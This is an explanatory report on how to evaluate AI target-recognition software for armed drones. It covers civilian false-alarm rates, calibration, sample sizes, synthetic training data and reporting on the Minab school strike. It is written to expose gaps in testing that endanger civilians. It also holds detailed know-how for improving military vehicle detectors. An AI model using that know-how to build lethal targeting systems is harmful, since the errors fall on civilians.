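The base-rate fallacy is ignoring b, for example by assuming that 99% of a detector's reports are correct because it wrongly reports only 1% of civilian vehicles as military. That is true only where military vehicles are common. To reach a precision of 95% when five of 1,000 vehicles are military, the detector could raise a false alarm on only about one civilian vehicle in 4,200.

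Base rates also vary within a war. Most vehicles moving in a trench zone may be military, while in a city 14 km behind it, like the one the Molniya struck, almost none may be. Base rates also change during a battle, because each destroyed tank leaves one fewer to find. The wrecks remain, and *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) lists telling a destroyed vehicle from a working one among the contextual decisions an autonomous drone would have to make. A drone sent out late in the day may therefore have much lower precision than one sent over the same ground in the morning, even with identical software.

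### From one frame to a whole search

A drone that searches for 200 seconds at 30 frames a second processes 6,000 frames. Suppose the chance of a false alarm in any one frame is 1 in 10,000. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during the search would be 1 − 0.9999^6,000, or 45%. In an hour of searching, the drone would produce about 11 false alarms.

Software can guard against false alarms by requiring several detections in a row. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance that three given consecutive frames all produce false alarms is one in a trillion, and the chance of such a run anywhere in the search is about six in a billion. This requirement takes almost no computing and greatly reduces false alarms from random errors, such as a flash of sunlight or a burst of image noise.

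The rule does little against a confuser, because successive frames of the same object are not independent. Suppose false alarms still occur in 1 frame in 10,000 on average, but always in runs of 60 frames, because each run comes from a confuser that stays in view for two seconds. Only about 1% of searches would then contain a false alarm, but each of those alarms would pass a three-frame rule, and the drone might attack. The two detectors have the same error rate per frame, so a useful test counts the civilian objects that the software would have attacked with all its rules switched on.

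Requiring repeated detections also makes the software miss some real targets. The runway study linked detections across frames and discarded the short sequences. This removed some false alarms, but the software also found fewer munitions. For a drone, the missed targets would tend to be vehicles that appear only briefly between trees.

A second check may help more if it relies on different evidence. After the number-plate software drew a box, its next stage tried to separate the characters inside and rejected 112 of the 158 erroneous detections. A drone might similarly check its camera's result against a heat image, although a tractor with a warm engine could cause a false alarm in both.

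Choosing the highest-scoring candidate, as Scaleout's software does, can increase the risk of selecting a civilian vehicle, because the highest score may be an unusually confident mistake by the detector. Suppose 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 scores above 0.95, while real tanks typically score about 0.8. A drone that passes 980 civilian vehicles has a 62% chance of meeting at least one that scores above 0.95, and it will usually select that vehicle over a tank. If the area contains no real targets, every candidate is an error and the drone selects the one with the highest score. A high minimum score would not exclude these high-scoring civilian vehicles. Testers would need to record which object the drone selects after a whole search, including searches of areas that contain no military vehicles.

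### Confidence and unknown objects

Confidence scores would be easier to use if they were calibrated, meaning that detections with a score of 0.9 were correct 90% of the time, and likewise for other scores. To check this, testers group detections by score and compare the average score in each group with the share that were correct.

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a badly calibrated experimental target recognition program that the US Air Force tested in 2021. The developers had given it data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence was 90%. He gave no sample size, so the figures are only a rough guide, but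 a confidence threshold of 0.8 would not have filtered out errors like these.

Calibration can also fail when the objects look exactly as they did in the test but fewer of them are military. Suppose half the vehicles in a test are military and a score of 0.9 is correct nine times out of ten, which means odds of 9 to 1. If only 20 of the 1,000 vehicles in a town are military, multiplying those odds by 20/980, the ratio of military to other vehicles, lowers the probability that the detection is correct to 16%. Engineers can correct the scores with a new set of labelled images, but they need to know the local proportion of military vehicles, and the simplest corrections leave the detections in the same order, so the most confident mistake would still rank first.

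A detector can, in principle, ignore objects that fit none of the classes its developers thought of, but a simple classifier has to put every image into one of its classes. Parrish, Corns and Schreiner (2025), in *Analyzing Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) of Armored Vehicles*, trained models on 1,066 pictures of armoured vehicles, sorted into 497 Western-made "friends" and 569 "foes" of Warsaw Pact design. Neither class was civilian, so a simple classifier trained on them would have to label a combine harvester as friend or foe. The classes are also based on who designed a vehicle, which is a poor guide to who is driving it in a war where both armies use Soviet tanks.

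Developers can add civilian classes or have the software reject anything that doesn't closely resemble a known class. Both probably help, but no list of classes will contain everything on a road, and the software may not reject confusers, which by definition resemble a known class. A test should therefore include some kinds of object that were absent from training and report false alarms on them separately. Otherwise it measures only how well the model handles civilian objects that its developers expected.

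### How much testing a claim needs

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise them in use. To interpret such a result, testers can calculate the highest false-alarm rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none in the test. With n independent civilian encounters and a false-alarm rate of p per encounter, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p close to 3/n.

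A test with no false alarms in 300 encounters shows only that the rate is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. One false alarm in 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%. Supporting a claim of less than 0.1% takes about 3,000 encounters with no false alarms, and a better detector would need just as many to support the same claim. Even a rate of 0.1% would produce about one false alarm for every 4.5 real detections in the example with five military vehicles.

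Requiring the encounters to be independent makes the task harder. Three hundred frames of one parked tractor are much closer to one encounter than to 300. The radar study's model correctly classified 274 bulldozer images, but they all show one type of bulldozer, so they provide little evidence about excavators or cranes. Randomly splitting video frames between training and testing also undermines independence, because the test will contain near-copies of training images. It is safer to reserve whole locations, days and individual vehicles for testing.

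An exercise by the US Army's 4th Infantry Division shows how easily a test can become too narrow. According to ExecutiveGov, the division spent a week training models to recognise its old target-practice vehicles as tanks. This was a sensible way to practise with the technology, but recognising familiar wrecks on a familiar range is easy. Success at it would be almost no evidence of how often the models would raise false alarms on a road with farm traffic.

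A good test probably needs two collections of civilian objects. One should match the traffic in the area where the weapon will operate, so that its false-alarm rate is a fair estimate of the rate in use. The other should contain the hardest cases testers can find, such as timber lorries, fire engines, construction machinery and civilian trucks built on a military chassis. The hard collection can reveal a dangerous weakness quickly, but its error rate will overstate the problem in ordinary traffic. Testers also need to break results down by distance, weather and type of object. Ten types at three distances in three kinds of weather make 90 combinations, so 300 encounters for each would total 27,000.

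### New places, new weather, new versions

A test result applies to conditions like those in the test. Detectors often perform worse when the weather, location or appearance of objects changes, according to *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review from Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes. This is a particular risk for military models, whose training sets tend to be small. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven, the US military's main AI targeting platform, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall but less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

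Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest using synthetic images to investigate such failures. A tester can render the same lorry on the same road a hundred times and change only the fog, which is nearly impossible with photographs. If false alarms begin at a certain density of fog, the tester has found a weakness to check with real images. The rendered images cannot show how often the error occurs in real fog, because of the synthetic-to-real gap.

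Fitting a model onto a small computer can change its errors too. Engineers often compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely or removing some of its connections. Steckler reports that the best detectors available for devices like those on drones perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. He doesn't separate the effect of compression from that of choosing a smaller model, and the figure isn't specific to civilian false alarms. It is still a strong reason to test the version that will be deployed, on the computer that will run it.

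A clean result over 3,000 encounters also applies only to the version tested, because an update may introduce new errors. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in autonomous driving, where fixing one problem creates another. Training cars on data from crashes, for instance, made their evasive manoeuvres so violent that the cars crashed more often. Similarly, retraining a detector to recognise tanks under snow might make it report snow-covered vans as tanks, even if its mAP improves. A developer who issues several versions a day, as Scaleout's chief executive envisages, could not stage 3,000 new encounters for each.

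A practical compromise would be to run each new version of the model on stored footage of thousands of civilian vehicles and list every object that has become a false alarm since the last version. But if developers keep adjusting the model until it passes, it will gradually become fitted to that footage. They would also need some test recordings that they never see, and new ones from each new area.

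### What published tests report

Published tests of military target recognition seldom seem to give a civilian false-alarm rate. Parrish and colleagues had no civilian class, and the radar study had one civilian-type machine. SPIE's *Fundamentals of Target Classification Using Deep Learning* describes a project that first separated targets from background clutter. One of the project's researchers said they would like to add a classifier that tells civilian vehicles from military ones. These studies are a small sample of a large literature, and armed forces may have better results that they keep secret. But a buyer who relied on studies like these would have no evidence about the error that matters most to civilians.

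The accuracy figures reported by Parrish and colleagues may also come from a small sample. Their best model scored 91% on the test images, and all the reported scores are consistent with a test set of only 32 images. If that was the size, the model got 29 right, and its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 98%. It was also the best of eight models, so some of its lead may be luck, and it scored only 85% on the larger validation set. Parrish and colleagues conclude that such accuracy seems insufficient for many combat situations.

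Fuller reporting is possible. Lenhard, Weinmann and Koch (2025), in *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection*, report the miss rate alongside mAP and analyze false positives separately. They wanted to detect drones against trees, where branches can look like rotor arms. Their best configuration cut the miss rate by up to 39.1 percentage points from their baseline and raised mAP by up to 62.8. Someone testing a vehicle detector could analyze false alarms on tractors and vans in the same way.

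Human performance on the same task is an important comparison, because a detector that makes many mistakes might still make fewer than a tired analyst. In 2021, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported a US Army test on satellite images in which AI alone had a precision of 44% and people alone about 85%. When analysts checked the places the AI flagged, precision exceeded 95%, and the work took about one hour instead of more than five. These results came from an officer's summary at an online event, without a sample size or a civilian error rate. They support letting software assist analysts, but give little support for letting it act alone. Precision also doesn't count objects the software missed, and analysts who look only at the places it flags won't find them.

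In the Pentagon data reported by Military Times, human analysts scored 84% and Maven 60%. The article gives no human figure for bad weather, when people presumably do worse as well. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) comes closer to measuring harm to the wrong people. Participants searched images for armed individuals, and the researchers counted how often they labelled an unarmed person as a target. Participants made significantly fewer such errors with a detector's help, but failed to look at targets about as often as without it. The experiment measured human errors with and without software on the same images, although being armed does not determine whether someone may be attacked.

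Human error can also be catastrophic. Parrish and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the captain fired because he believed it was a fighter. A fair comparison between people and software has to give both the same images, the same time and the same mixture of civilian and military objects. None of the vehicle studies above does this for civilian false alarms.

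### Should tests include protected emblems?

Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that tests of targeting software should include the red cross, red crescent and red crystal, emblems that mark people and objects specially protected under the Geneva Conventions. The article says the US Department of Defense does not specifically require targeting algorithms to recognise aid workers and has no clear standard for measuring whether they do. It adds that the emblems appear to be missing from training sets or treated as background, so a model may respond to an aid convoy's military-looking features, such as armoured vehicles driving in formation, and ignore the markings.

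The article mainly proposes a pass/fail test, which the software fails if it recommends a strike when a protected emblem is present. Commanders would also have to confirm before deployment that the system had been validated for local aid organisations and civilian conditions. The ICRC would set up a working group on training data and standards. The article bases the duty on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I and the corresponding customary rule, though only the customary rule binds the United States.

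The proposal seems right as a minimum. Emblems are standardised, testers can photograph or paint as many as they need, and a failure would be hard to excuse. The article acknowledges that an enemy might misuse emblems to protect its tanks, but argues that such misuse is already illegal and does not remove the duty to protect real ambulances.

With the narrow camera described earlier, a one-metre cross is still only about 12 pixels wide at 100 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers that distance in five seconds, so it would need to recognise the emblem and abandon the attack in that time. A test on close-up photographs would miss this problem. The number of trials also matters, because software that passes ten out of ten could still fail about a quarter of the time. Testers would have to measure recall on real targets too, because software that never recommends a strike would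 pass perfectly.

Most civilians carry no emblem, which limits what such a test can achieve. Just Security cites a 2021 US strike in Kabul that killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, and a 2023 Israeli strike in southern Lebanon that killed a woman and her three granddaughters. In both cases, people had loaded water jugs into a civilian car. The article suggests that software may have matched this to a pattern associated with car bombs, but acknowledges that outsiders cannot know how the targets were selected. It mentions no emblem on either car. The World Central Kitchen convoy that Israel struck in 2024 was visibly marked, but with an aid group's logo rather than a protected emblem, so the test would have to cover such logos as well.

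### The school in Minab

The same article also cites the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, but cautions that AI's role was not yet clear. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) says a US military inquiry preliminarily found that American forces carried out the attack, and that most of the dead were children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites a higher count from Iranian state media of 168 children and 14 teachers.

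The best-supported explanation is outdated intelligence. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and US databases still listed it as military. Satellite images showed new walls, separate entrances and a playground. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, relaying Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon inquiry, says an analyst had noticed some of the changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The New Arab relays a claim from three CNN sources that staff ignored repeated alerts to recheck old intelligence because they were in a hurry.

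AI was part of the wider operation. Maven combined intelligence and helped generate and rank targets, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI was to blame. It added that Anthropic's language model Claude, which works with Maven, helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials told Bloomberg that some military staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

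It remains unclear what the software did with this site. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. The New Indian Express says the available reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack a school. Both may be true, since software can recommend a target that a person then approves. As of 23 October 2026, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry. None of these accounts says that an image detector mistook the school for a military building.

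Minab is therefore weak evidence about detectors' false-alarm rates. Testing for protected emblems would probably not have prevented the strike either, because no account mentions one on the school. A more relevant test would put known schools and clinics into a targeting database under old military labels, supply current satellite images, and count how many the system flags as mislabeled before a person approves a strike. Some experts hope for such checks. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a proposal to automatically compare military records with public services such as Google Maps and send discrepancies to a person for review.

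## How well do models trained on synthetic images recognise real military vehicles?

Detectors trained only on synthetic images have usually done much worse at recognising real military vehicles in photographs than detectors trained on a few hundred real images. Synthetic images are more useful as a supplement to real ones, particularly when a developer has only a handful of photographs. But most of the experiments measure how well a detector tells one military vehicle from another, so they provide little evidence about how it would classify a civilian vehicle such as a farm lorry.

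### Why real images are scarce

Few people can photograph an enemy's missile launcher from every side, in every season and from the height of a drone. Armed forces also restrict access to many of the images that do exist, as Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*. They add that a collection can go out of date when an army upgrades or repaints its vehicles, or starts to use them differently.

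The resulting collections are small. Berndt's *Teaching AI to Spot Vehicles When Real Data Is Scarce* describes starting with 420 hand-labelled images at the software company Systematic. Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, gathered 959 photographs of 15 types of vehicle from the web. Most were close-ups, so they poorly match what a drone's camera records from a kilometre away.

### Four ways to make a synthetic image

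The traditional way to make synthetic images is to render them from a three-dimensional model of the vehicle, which is a mesh of flat polygons with an image of paint or camouflage on its surface. TNO rendered its vehicles in Blender, a free graphics program, and surrounded each one with 360-degree photographs that provided the background and lighting.

Rendered vehicles tend to be too simple and too clean. TNO's model of the M109 howitzer had only 625 polygons, while its model of the T-90 tank had 12,261. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite research showing that fine texture varies less in synthetic images than in real ones. A virtual camera also has no lens flaws or electrical noise unless the developer adds them. Rendered vehicles may hover above the ground or lean at an angle that doesn't match the slope, so Berndt's software calculates how each vehicle should tilt on the terrain.

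Developers can make up for some of this with domain randomisation, which means changing the lighting, viewpoint, background and paint at random from one image to the next, sometimes well beyond what is realistic. If the training images vary enough, a real photograph should be just one more variation. The method only covers variations that somebody thought of. It also tends to destroy context, since random placement ignores where crews park their vehicles, such as along hedges or under trees.

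Pasting a cut-out of a vehicle into a real photograph keeps the real background, with its clutter and sensor noise, but the cut-out may be sharper than its surroundings, have shadows on the wrong side or be the wrong size for its distance. Inpainting, a generative technique, can blend the vehicle into the scene more smoothly. Snel, Eker and colleagues (2025) studied inpainting for drone footage, and Hofmeijer and colleagues report that it improved vehicle detection by adding examples of the rarer classes.

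A diffusion model can generate the whole picture. It starts from random noise and removes a little at a time until an image matching a written description remains. General-purpose diffusion models are trained on huge numbers of photographs, but few of those photographs show any particular army vehicle, so a generated vehicle may look convincing but have the wrong wheels or turret. Developers can adapt such a model with a handful of real photographs using LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

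Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026), in *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, found that even after adaptation, their models kept producing vehicles seen from the front or slightly to one side, whatever angle the description specified. Unlike rendering software, a diffusion model also doesn't record where the vehicle is in the image. The researchers therefore had a second model draw one box in each image, and they labelled the box with the vehicle class that the image's generator had been adapted to produce.

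### How the gap arises

A detector learns whatever separates the marked boxes from the rest of its training images, which can include side effects of how the images were made. Suppose the rendered tanks have smooth surfaces and the photographs behind them are grainy. The detector can then find every tank in the training images by looking for smooth patches. In a real photograph, the tank is as grainy as the field around it, so the detector misses it. It may also mistake the polished bonnet of a car for a tank.

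Researchers call this shortcut learning. Even a few real photographs in the training set make the shortcut fail. Hofmeijer and colleagues offer this as one possible reason why small numbers of real images help so much, but they regard the question as open. One study they cite found that detectors trained on real images differ from those trained on synthetic images mainly in their later layers, which combine simple patterns such as edges into objects. If that is right, real photographs may only have to correct how the model combines patterns it already knows, which would take far fewer examples than learning the patterns from scratch.

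A detector can perform well on real photographs without representing real and rendered images alike. Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues found this in a detector trained on both, where the two kinds of image still formed clearly separate groups in its internal features.

Hofmeijer and colleagues doubt that developers can close the gap completely, because some real-world variation is unpredictable. War seems likely to increase this variation, because crews weld on improvised armour, pile branches on the roof and drive with parts missing. No catalogue of 3D models will include every result.

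### From four vehicle types to fifteen

In early work, TNO researchers rendered 800 images each of four vehicles: a scout car, an armoured personnel carrier, a howitzer and an army truck. A detector trained only on these images reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 95% on real photographs, under the usual rule that predicted and true boxes must overlap by half. Performance fell when the researchers reduced any one kind of variation in the training images, for example by using four background scenes instead of 100, or three camera distances instead of a continuous range from 10 to 100 metres.

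Those four vehicles look quite different from one another. *Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples* (Heslinga, Eker and colleagues, 2024) set a harder task with 15 types, including several similar tanks and howitzers. The researchers trained a detector on 12,000 rendered images and tested it on 449 photographs from the web. It reached 41% mAP under the same overlap rule, and they judged its performance insufficient for meaningful deployment.

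The rendered images were much more useful when combined with real ones. Training on 30 photographs, two of each type, gave a mAP of 38% without the rendered images and 70% with them. Eight photographs of each type gave 71% without any rendered images. In this test, then, adding 12,000 rendered images improved mAP about as much as adding 90 photographs. Rendering that many images could be well worth the effort for a vehicle nobody can get near, but may not be for one that is easy to photograph, such as a vehicle displayed at an arms fair.

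The benefit also shrank as the number of photographs grew. With 24 of each type, adding the rendered images raised mAP only from 87% to 89%. Heslinga, Eker and colleagues repeated the test with Grounding DINO, a larger detector pretrained on a vast collection of images and text. It reached 95% with the rendered images and 24 photographs of each type, but only 37% with the rendered images alone. Starting from a better model didn't close the gap between training with photographs and training without them. Grounding DINO may also run too slowly on a cheap drone's computer.

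Much of the difficulty in this test comes from telling similar types of military vehicle apart, which matters little for distinction. Raising the score from 41% to 95% therefore doesn't show that the detector became safer around civilian traffic.

Accuracy also varied widely around the average. *Balancing 3D-model fidelity for training a vehicle detector on simulated data* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2024) reports that TNO's detector, trained only on rendered images, identified some vehicle types correctly up to 85% of the time and others never. It tended to do better on types with more detailed 3D models. It also strongly tended to predict certain types, including both army trucks (a DAF and a Scania).

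Both companies also make civilian lorries. A detector that tends to predict "Scania army truck" may well give a civilian Scania lorry the same label. The test couldn't measure this because it had no class of civilian lorries.

Eker and colleagues tried to even out the predictions by simplifying the 3D models to about 1,000 polygons each. This helped somewhat, but with Grounding DINO it lowered mAP from 39% to between 33% and 36%. They concluded that developers should improve the crude 3D models instead of degrading the good ones, and that the quality of the surface texture may matter more than the number of polygons. They read earlier research as favouring detailed and realistic images, but Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies in which variety helped more than realism. A developer can pursue both by varying well-made models, but these studies do not settle which a small firm should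 choose if it cannot do both.

A field experiment relevant to the US Army tested synthetic training on a small drone. The researchers compared a detector trained on large public collections of general images with one also trained on synthetic images of the targets. Adding the synthetic images improved average precision by over 40%. This is useful evidence because the researchers tested the detectors in the field instead of on photographs from the web. But the baseline was probably weak, since general image collections contain few labelled military vehicles. The experiment supports using synthetic images of tanks when few real ones are available, but it doesn't show how synthetic images compare with real ones as training data.

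### Diffusion images

In April 2026, Fokkinga and colleagues reused TNO's 15 vehicle types and 449 test photographs to test diffusion. They adapted a separate copy of the image generator FLUX to each type, using either 8 or 24 real photographs, and generated 150 images per type. They then trained RF-DETR, a recent detector, on different mixtures of real, rendered and generated images. The table compares their results with those from 2024, which used a different detector and 800 rendered images per type instead of 150. All figures are mAP under the half-overlap rule.

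| Training images | 2024, Mask R-CNN detector | 2026, RF-DETR detector |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered only | 41% | 27% |
| Generated only, from 8 photographs per type | not tested | 49% |
| Generated only, from 24 photographs per type | not tested | 58% |
| 8 photographs per type | 71% | 63% |
| 8 photographs plus generated | not tested | 71% |
| 8 photographs plus rendered | 83% | 78% |
| 24 photographs per type | 87% | 83% |
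| 24 photographs plus generated | not tested | 86% |
| 24 photographs plus rendered | 89% | 88% |

Detectors trained only on generated images did better than those trained only on rendered ones, but the image generators had the advantage of having learned from real photographs of the same vehicle types. The researchers also used 150 further photographs to decide which version of each detector to keep, so even the "rendered only" result depended slightly on real data. A developer with no real photographs might do worse.

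Training on the eight photographs gave a mAP of 63%, against 49% for training on images generated from them. This isn't very surprising, because although the generator can put a Boxer armoured vehicle in a sandstorm, its specific information about the Boxer comes only from those eight photographs and its earlier training. Rendered images worked better as a supplement than generated ones, probably because rendering covers more angles.

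Fokkinga and colleagues gave the generator outlines of rendered vehicles to fill in, so that it would produce images from more angles. Adding these images and the ordinary rendered ones to eight photographs per type raised mAP to 83%, the same as with 24 photographs per type alone. Adding both to 24 photographs per type raised it to 89%, the best result in the study.

The test photographs may make diffusion look better than it is, because most are close-ups and FLUX tends to produce close frontal views. The researchers noticed that the outline method left vehicles sharper than their backgrounds. This did no apparent harm when the vehicle filled the picture, but they warn that it could matter with small or distant objects, which is how a drone searching for targets will usually first see a vehicle.

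### When synthetic images made a detector worse

*Generating Synthetic Image Data with Blender to Address Data Scarcity* (Berndt, Christensen and Jochumsen, 2026), published in July, reports a similar experiment by Berndt's team at Systematic. The team rendered 420 images of trucks, tanks and surface-to-air missile systems to match their 420 real ones. They then trained RF-DETR on all the rendered images plus 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the real ones, and compared each resulting detector with one trained on the same real images alone.

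Berndt reports results on 320 real images held out from training. With 21 real images for training, adding the rendered ones raised recall from 20% to 41%, and precision rose slightly. With 42 real images, adding them raised recall from 23% to 38% and precision from 81% to 86%. Even with the rendered images, both detectors missed more than half of the vehicles.

Adding rendered images to all 420 real ones made the detector worse overall. Precision rose to 97%, but recall fell to 48%, and a score that combines the two dropped from 76% to 65%. Berndt concludes that synthetic images help most when real ones are very scarce and can make a detector worse once there are enough real ones. The team also trained a detector on rendered images alone, but Berndt gives no score for it.

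This decline is hard to reconcile with TNO's results. TNO used the same kind of detector and a similar number of photographs (360), and found that rendered images still raised mAP from 83% to 88%. The choice of measure may explain the difference. If Berndt's team kept the same confidence threshold throughout, rendered images that merely made the detector less confident would lower recall and raise precision, but might hardly change mAP. In that case, lowering the threshold might recover many of the missed vehicles. The two teams also used different 3D models and test images, either of which could matter just as much.

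The 97% precision doesn't show that the model can tell civilian vehicles from military ones, because Berndt doesn't describe any civilian vehicles in the 320 images. He mentions "a few more false alarms" in some of the mixtures but gives no rate.

### Synthetic-only training for radar

The best recent result for a model trained without any real images comes from radar. Camus, Houssay and colleagues trained classifiers on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types and tested them on real measurements (*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, 2025). They downloaded one ordinary 3D model of each type from the internet and deliberately didn't adjust the 3D models to match the vehicles in the test.

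The synthetic radar images came from two simulators that simplify physics in different ways. One searches a 3D model for shapes that reflect radar strongly, such as flat plates and corners, and calculates each reflection from a formula. The other traces virtual rays through up to five bounces. Classifiers trained on the first simulator's images were 80.6% accurate, compared with 86.4% for the second simulator and 87.9% for both together. The 3D models and the learning method were the same, so the gap of almost six percentage points between the simulators must come largely from how each one models reflections. Combining them helped a little, presumably because they make different errors.

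The model had most trouble distinguishing two similar Soviet tanks, labelling 20.4% of T-72 images as T-62s. If the two count as one class, accuracy rises to about 92%. Camus and colleagues report similar results with another radar and other targets, in a trial where the team that trained the model had never seen the test data. That makes it less likely that they unconsciously fitted their method to one familiar data set.

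Small changes in the test can sharply reduce such figures. An earlier team reached nearly 95% accuracy with synthetic-only training, but according to Camus and colleagues, accuracy fell to 66% in a slightly less favourable test. The team used a public data set whose makers had drawn on detailed knowledge of the measured vehicles to make the simulations match. An army rarely knows the enemy's vehicles in such detail.

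The 88% for radar can't be compared directly with TNO's 27% or 41% for photographs. The radar model only had to classify the vehicle in a small image that always contained one, whereas TNO's detectors also had to find it. The radar model's only possible mistake was to confuse one of the ten types with another. The test therefore couldn't measure how often the model would report a target where there was none, which is the kind of false alarm that matters when a drone searches a road.

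### What counted as a non-target

TNO's 15 types and the three kinds of vehicle that Systematic describes are all military. The radar test included a bulldozer, but as one of the ten targets, and the model recognised it 99% of the time. None of these experiments had a class for people or reported a civilian false-alarm rate. A few of TNO's web photographs may show a civilian car in the background, and a detection on that car would lower the mAP slightly, but nobody counted such mistakes separately.

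Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues list the presence of non-targets among the things a simulation can vary, but they didn't vary it in their vehicle experiments. Camus and colleagues write that a robust training set must include "potential confusing objects", but they didn't add any beyond the ten types. These omissions are understandable in research on whether synthetic training works at all. They become a serious gap if a manufacturer cites the same scores as evidence that a weapon can distinguish military from civilian vehicles.

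Scaleout's partnership with AI Verse is a company claim about where training images will come from, not evidence that any particular detector works. Accounts of the ALMA demonstration don't show that its detector was trained on synthetic images, so its selection of an armoured engineering vehicle isn't evidence that such training works. A buyer would need to know which civilian objects appear in AI Verse's images, and how often a detector trained on those images misidentifies real civilian vehicles as targets.

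### Tanks and empty fields

A detector can get an excellent score on military vehicles in empty countryside without learning anything specifically military. Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, describe a simplified classifier that helps to explain why. During training, it gives every visual feature a weight:

weight ∝ average presence in targets − average presence in non-targets

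An object's score is the sum of the weights of its features. Features found only in targets add much more to the score than features that targets and non-targets share.

Suppose the targets are army trucks and there are only two features. One is a large body on wheels, which every army truck and every civilian lorry has. The other is military fittings, such as a gun mount, which are visible in 60% of army truck images and on no civilian lorry. The table shows what the classifier learns from three sets of non-targets.

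| Non-targets in training | Weight of body on wheels | Weight of military fittings | Score of army truck, fittings visible | Score of civilian lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty fields only | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Half fields, half lorries | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Lorries only | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

If the developer sets the threshold at 60% of the highest score, only the classifier trained on empty fields will report the civilian lorry as a target. Its training images are labelled correctly, but nothing in them trains it to distinguish an army truck from any other large vehicle.

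Adding lorries to the training images makes the two safer classifiers miss army trucks whose fittings are hidden, because these trucks get the same score as civilian lorries. In a test with only army trucks and empty fields, those two classifiers would miss 40% of the trucks, while the classifier trained on fields would find every truck with no false alarms. A developer who relied on that test would choose the classifier trained on fields, even though it is the most dangerous to civilians.

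The choice is harder at a distance, because more training images can't help when the fittings are too small for the camera to capture. The developer must then accept missing many military trucks, accept flagging many civilian trucks as military, or have the drone fly closer before it classifies the truck.

Real detectors are more complicated than this. Several of those described above were first trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs that includes cars, buses and trucks, and they may have kept some ability to recognise ordinary lorries. A detector with 15 military types also has to learn finer details than wheels, but these are the details that separate a Leopard tank from an Abrams. If the training images include no cranes, training on them does not directly correct a detector that would label a crane as a howitzer.

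### Could rendering supply the missing civilians?

Software that renders tanks can also render civilian vehicles, such as timber lorries, combine harvesters and fire engines. It can produce scenes that may be rare in real photographs, such as a lorry with pipes on its roof that resemble a gun barrel. In principle, training on synthetic images could therefore make a detector safer for civilians than training on a small collection of real photographs.

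Mital and colleagues, from the Alan Turing Institute and a US Army laboratory, seem to have come closest to testing this idea. They used infrared videos of six military vehicles, a pickup truck and an SUV, which the US Army recorded in 2006. They chose night footage shot from 1,000 to 2,000 metres away, which resembles a drone's task more closely than web photographs do. Their main detector was YOLOv8 Nano, the same small model that Scaleout used.

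A detector trained on 9,000 real images showing eight vehicles from the front and rear reached an mAP of 90.0% on real images from the side. After 9,000 rendered images that included side views of all eight vehicles were added to the training set, mAP rose to 94.6% and the detector mistook background for a vehicle far less often. In a separate comparison that kept the total number of images constant, training on 5% real and 95% rendered images worked about as well as training on real images alone.

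But the rendered images slightly increased the confusion between some of the vehicles, including the SUV and the BTR-70, an armoured personnel carrier. A developer who looked only at mAP would have missed this, because mAP clearly improved. Mital and colleagues describe the confusion in both directions, but their detailed analysis concerns SUVs labelled as BTR-70s, the error that would endanger civilians.

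To find the cause, the researchers covered random parts of the images and measured how the detector's scores changed. Hot surfaces look bright in infrared, and the detector was apparently confusing the SUV's hot bonnet with the BTR-70's hot exhaust, which can appear in a similar place when the vehicles face opposite ways. The rendered SUV also had an unrealistically shiny body, so its sides and rear didn't resemble those of the real one. After they made the surface duller and retrained the detector, these confusions fell from 57 to 24.

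To reduce mix-ups between the BTR-70 and an anti-aircraft vehicle, they did the opposite and made the rendered anti-aircraft vehicle's engine much darker than the real one, so that the detector would rely less on the bright spot the two vehicles shared. With both changes, mAP reached 96.1%. More realism helped in one case and less in the other, which suggests that finding out why a detector makes a particular mistake may matter more than the general argument about realism and variety.

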